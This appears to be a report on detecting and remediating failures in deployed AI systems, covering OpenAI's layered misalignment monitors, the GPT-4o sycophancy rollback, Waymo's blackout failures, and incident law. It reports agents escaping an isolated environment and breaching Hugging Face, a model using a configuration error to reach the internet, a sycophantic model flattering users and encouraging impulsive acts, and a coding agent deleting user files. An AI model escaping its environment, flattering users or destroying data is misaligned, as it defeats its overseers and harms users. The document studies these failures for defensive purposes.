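Loosening the privacy rules that hampered Anthropic's engineers would expose many users' private data to find a handful of failures. Relying on conversations that users submit as feedback avoids this, but the sample is biased towards failures that users notice and report. Anthropic says it will develop tools for investigating users' reports while protecting their privacy.

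A developer can also record events instead of text. For the coding agent, a log could contain the time, the state of storage, each delete command and whether a backup existed. The developer could use it to find sessions in which the agent deleted files during an outage, then ask those users for permission to read the rest of the session. This search would also return some harmless sessions, because the log doesn't show whether the user had asked for the deletion.

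Complete records are also expensive. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would be impractically expensive for a bank to log every model call, reasoning step and tool use of its agents, and that the data are often held by several companies that don't share them. They also cite an Anthropic finding that checking outputs in real time can add more than 20% to the cost of running a model. The coding agent's developer would spend much less if it kept full records only for sessions with storage errors, plus a small random sample. But it has to keep them long enough. If it erases them after 30 days and a user discovers a missing folder after 60, nobody can establish what happened.

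### Monitoring at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI greatly expanded the monitoring of its own agents after some of them broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), the company admitted that its monitors for misaligned behaviour had not been running during the evaluations in which the incident began. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with four layers:

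- Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity.
- Layer 1 is a model that reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use.
- Layer 2 is an investigative agent that reconstructs the case and can run code in an isolated environment.
- Layer 3 is an automated investigation for sensitive work, which compares the session with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person.

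OpenAI uses this arrangement because of the base-rate problem. It tunes the probes to catch as much as possible and accepts false alarms, which the more expensive layers remove. It is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends layer 1 a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. If a service had 10 million sessions a month and the probes never flagged a failure that happens once in 100,000 sessions, the sample would include about five examples a month. For a failure as rare as the coding agent's, it would include one every four months, and layer 1 would still have to recognise it.

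The most sensitive work, which includes training runs for the most advanced models and internal use of the coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to layer 1, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Layer 1 runs its checks at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work, and OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that monitoring also covers selected external uses.

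OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the recorded activity from the Hugging Face incident. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, which would have left plenty of time to intervene. But OpenAI had strengthened the system because of this incident, so the replay is weak evidence about other kinds of incidents. A real case from September is more informative. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that a model in training used a configuration error to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that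 outside testing found gaps in an earlier version of the system.

Srikumar and Nguyen report that an internal Meta agent exposed sensitive data for two hours in March 2026 before anyone caught it. Fifteen minutes is fast by comparison, but it is too slow to stop a permanent deletion. The agent that followed folder pointers into a developer's live files finished deleting them in under two minutes. Actions that nobody can undo have to be checked before they happen.

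Anthropic is working on monitors that read a model's internal activity, because the model's written reasoning may become less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Outsiders may eventually learn more about how well such oversight works, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how well they oversee their agents' actions. It also says the company plans to have independent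 evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

A monitor of this kind may detect an agent that knows it is breaking a rule. It would probably be less useful if the hypothetical coding agent deleted a folder because a failing storage service had wrongly reported it empty. The agent's internal activity might look much the same as during an ordinary clean-up, and the mistake would be visible only in the storage log.

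## Planning remediation before and after a failure

When storage fails, the developer of the hypothetical coding agent has little time to decide what to do. Suppose a large outage lasts two hours, and the agent would make 60 evenly spaced deletions if nobody intervened. If it loses its permission to delete after two minutes, it will make about one deletion. If engineers first spend half an hour finding someone with the authority to revoke that permission, it will make about 15. The developer therefore needs to make most of the decisions beforehand, as bridge owners do in their plans of action.

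### A plan for the coding agent

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Ten failed storage requests in one minute, or a test folder with known contents appears empty |
| Immediate restriction | Software outside the agent removes its permission to delete or overwrite stored files |
| Who may order it | The software acts by itself, and any engineer on duty can also order it |
| Fallback for users | The agent lists the files it would have deleted, and the user decides after storage recovers |
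| Test for restoring service | One hour without a trigger, and file listings that match an independent index. The plan's named owner then restores the permission |
| Permanent repair | The agent's software stops treating a failed request as an empty folder, and deleted files stay recoverable for 30 days |
| Test of the repair | 3,000 clean sessions in recreated outages of several kinds |
| Report | A message to affected users within a day, and a written account of the cause within two weeks |

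A lower trigger level reacts sooner but produces more false triggers. Suppose storage normally returns one error a minute on average, at random. A trigger set at ten errors in a minute would go off by chance about once in 17 years, while one set at five would do so about 1,900 times a year. Since each restriction lasts at least an hour, the lower setting would leave users unable to delete files for about a fifth of the year. Real errors come in bursts, so both settings would produce more false triggers than these figures suggest.

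The test folder is there to catch false reports of empty folders, which don't raise the error count. It won't reveal a fault that affects only other folders.

Any engineer can impose the restriction, but only the owner can lift it, because lifting it too early can destroy users' files, while an unnecessary restriction annoys them for an hour.

If the fallback only queued the agent's deletions until storage recovered, the agent would delete the same files an hour later. It has to confirm each deletion first, either with the user or by checking the folder again.

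### Choosing a response

The developer could also respond in other ways, and some of them can be combined.

| Response | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict a function | Users can't do some legitimate work | The agent gets the same result with another tool |
| Fall back to an older model | Users lose the new version's improvements | The older model has the same fault |
| Retrain | Takes time, and may change other behaviour | The model learns the known examples only |
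| Add a filter | Blocks some harmless actions | The failure takes a form that the filter doesn't recognise |
| Withdraw the system | Everyone loses the service | Stopping leaves work half done or does harm itself |

For the coding agent, restricting deletion is the least disruptive option. Withdrawing the agent for the same two hours would interrupt about 28,000 sessions, most of which don't need the failing storage. Reverting to an older version would help only if the developer knew that it handled outages better. But the restriction has to cover overwriting and the command line as well as the delete button, or the agent may destroy a file another way.

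Retraining and filters work better as permanent repairs than as first responses, and both tend to be too narrow. Suppose 80% of the agent's deletions follow a false report that a folder is empty, and 20% happen while storage is only partly restored. A developer who knows only about the false reports might add a filter that catches all of them. The deletion rate during outages would fall from 1% to 0.2%, but the agent would still delete data about once a month.

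### Verifying the repair

Before testing the repair, the evaluator should reproduce the failure in the unrepaired version. If the old version doesn't fail in the recreated outage either, a clean result for the new one means nothing. The evaluator can then:

1. Run the repaired version in the same conditions, including the exact storage responses that preceded real deletions.
2. Vary the conditions, for example with a slow recovery or a false report that a file has been saved.
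3. Check that the agent still deletes files when it should. An agent that refuses every deletion would pass the first two tests.
4. Examine every session in the next real outage, with the automatic restriction still in place.

By the rule of three, about 300 trials without a failure would put an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate during outages, which was the agent's rate before the repair. That would show only that the new version is probably better than the old one. About 3,000 such trials would lower the bound to 0.1%, or one deletion every two months.

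The narrow filter leaves a failure rate of 0.2%. At that rate, 300 realistic trials would show no failures about 55% of the time, but 3,000 trials would show none only about 0.2% of the time. If all the trials used false reports of empty folders, the filter would pass no matter how many trials the evaluator ran. Replaying one recorded outage 3,000 times has the same weakness, because it mostly tests one outage.

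### Why the earlier failure still counts

Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some Conservative Stopping Rules for the Operational Testing of Safety-Critical Software*, showed that treating a repaired system as new and repeating the original test isn't always cautious, because it ignores the earlier failure as well as the earlier successes. The failure is evidence that the system was less reliable than people hoped. The repair may not have worked, may have added a new fault, or may have removed only one of several.

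Bayesian rules can keep the failure in the calculation. Suppose an evaluator starts with a uniform prior and wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. This takes about 300 trials with no failures, or about 470 in total with one failure. If the failure came on trial 20, the evaluator needs about 450 more clean trials, compared with about 300 if they start again. If it came on trial 250, they need only about 220 more, so starting again is stricter. A cautious evaluator can use whichever number is larger.

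Salako and Muhammad reach a compatible result when the prior is only partly specified. The lowest justified confidence that future uses will all succeed rises with each past success and falls with each past failure. Their model assumes a constant failure rate, so an evaluator who applies it across a repair is assuming that the repair did not change that rate.

Counting failures from before a repair can greatly increase the testing required. If the coding agent deleted data in 5 of 500 outage sessions before the repair, counting all five would raise the number of clean trials needed for a 0.1% bound from 3,000 to about 10,000. The objection to counting them is that a good repair changes the system. If the developer has removed the agent's only means of permanent deletion, and engineers can verify this from the code, the old failures are weak evidence about the new version. The old failures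 matter much more after retraining, because nobody can inspect the model and confirm that the cause is gone.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why its checks before release did not catch the problem.

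The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy.

The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The release process did not include a test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive results. A larger trial that measured the same things would probably not have helped, since people often like being flattered.

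OpenAI began rolling out a sycophantic version of GPT‑4o on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, it could see the problem clearly from user feedback and internal signals. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new problems. The sycophantic version was in use for up to five days, in a product with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

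Both emergency measures were fairly safe. The new instructions were a quick, partial fix, and people had already used the older model widely. Neither measure changed the process that had approved the update. To change that process, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when other measurements look good, and sometimes give volunteers early access.

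Rolling back ended the immediate problem, but only later models could show whether the new process worked. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reported a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). This suggests real progress on a failure that OpenAI had started to measure, but it provides little evidence about failures that nobody is measuring.

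### Waymo and the San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it could proceed, and waited for the answer. Waymo had introduced these checks early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time, so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed.

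A queue like this can fail suddenly. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles in March 2026. If all 70 are on duty and each request takes 30 seconds, they can answer 140 requests a minute. At 130 a minute there is little delay, but at 160 the backlog grows by 20 every minute. After an hour, 1,200 cars are in the queue and a new request waits almost nine minutes, a delay that testing one car at one dark signal would never reveal.

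The timeline below combines Waymo's filing to the state regulator (2026), the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), and text messages published in Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
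| About 3 pm | City dispatchers begin calling Waymo's emergency hotline |
| About 5 pm | Requests to remote workers rise well above normal |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor texts Waymo's chief executive about a blocked fire engine |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about stopped cars |
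| 8:24 pm | The chief executive tells the mayor that all reported locations are clear |

Waymo could see the surge in requests, but people outside the company had to press it to act. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times for a total of over two and a half hours, most of it on hold. SFMTA describes a warning six months earlier, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called the same hotline five times without an effective response and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

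Suspending the service left the robotaxis obstructing the streets, so the plan also needs a way to move each car without relying on the overloaded remote workers.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. News reports of more than 1,500 stalled cars mistook the number of stops for the number of cars. Some of the stops also had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers moved a car, while SFMTA counted at least four.

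Philip Koopman, a self-driving vehicle safety expert, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo's San Francisco outage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argued that regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could cut power, damage roads and disrupt communications at the same time, so a fix designed for blackouts might not be enough.

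Waymo's repairs addressed the backlog. A sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals now sets off an internal alert. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there no longer need to contact remote workers at dark signals, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo told city supervisors that it had also improved staffing for major incidents, but it would not say how many people it had added or commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" notices to its software. Starting July 1, 2026, a state law required operators to answer emergency workers' calls within 30 seconds.

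San Francisco asked regulators to require companies to write emergency plans and test them in exercises with the city. In May 2026, state regulators asked Waymo to describe its procedures for disruptions, and in August they approved its expansion. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) shows that staff checked whether the passenger safety plan met the commission's requirements. They left it to another agency to assess whether the cars can drive safely, so the approval is not evidence that the blackout repair works.

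### Later tests of Waymo's repairs

Later events are only indirect evidence about the blackout repair, because they had different causes. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how idling Waymo cars ran out of battery during holiday gridlock in July 2026 and blocked traffic for hours. Marking a region as blacked out would not prevent that, and the wider problem of one event stopping many cars remained.

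Waymo's repair for flooded roads is a clearer example of one that failed. In May 2026, after a car drove into a flooded road in San Antonio, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles and issued a software update. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that another car later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta. In November, cars got stuck on wet streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused service there.

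The following week, Waymo paused service before the next storm arrived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026). This time a forecast triggered the pause instead of a stalled car. Pausing early is safer while the permanent repair is unfinished, but riders lose the service even if the storm turns out to be mild.

Waymo's first restriction on driving near motorway construction covered too small an area. After its cars entered construction zones in Phoenix, the company restricted motorway driving there while engineers looked for a fix. On May 18, seven more cars entered construction lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). Waymo took its whole fleet off motorways the next day and decided on a formal recall on June 8. *Part 573 Safety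 Recall Report 26E035* (2026), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a fault in how the software recognised construction zones and weighed them against other hazards, and does not tie that fault to Phoenix.

The eventual fix apparently failed too. Hatlestad (2026), a transport campaigner, reports in a critical article, *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, that three more cars drove into a construction closure on a California motorway. In November, the state barred Waymo from its motorways, citing incidents with construction sites and emergency vehicles.

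Koopman asks in *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* why the company did not treat such problems as safety defects from the start, and how many other quick fixes the public hasn't heard about. An early restriction is still better than waiting for a full diagnosis, but it should cover every place where the dangerous condition could occur and stay in force until the repair has passed a test in those places.

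### Legal duties in December 2026

The main AI laws on incidents cover a narrow set of developers and harms. Under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. This duty took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duty took effect. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets specific deadlines.

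| Rules | Status | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | In use, voluntary | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
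| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours |

The EU code also calls for updates at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that.

The AI Act has stricter repair rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. A provider that has reason to think its system violates the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. These rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

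California's law requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to report "critical safety incidents". These include loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The largest developers must also publish and follow a framework for responding to such incidents, but the law doesn't prescribe any particular repair.

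Five deleted folders a month would not count as a critical safety incident under California law. Under EU law, a deletion might count as serious harm to property if the data were valuable enough, but most deletions would not. The coding agent's developer therefore can't take its reporting deadline from these laws. The plan gives the developer one day to tell users, because they may still have copies of the missing files on a laptop or in an old backup, and those copies may not last long.
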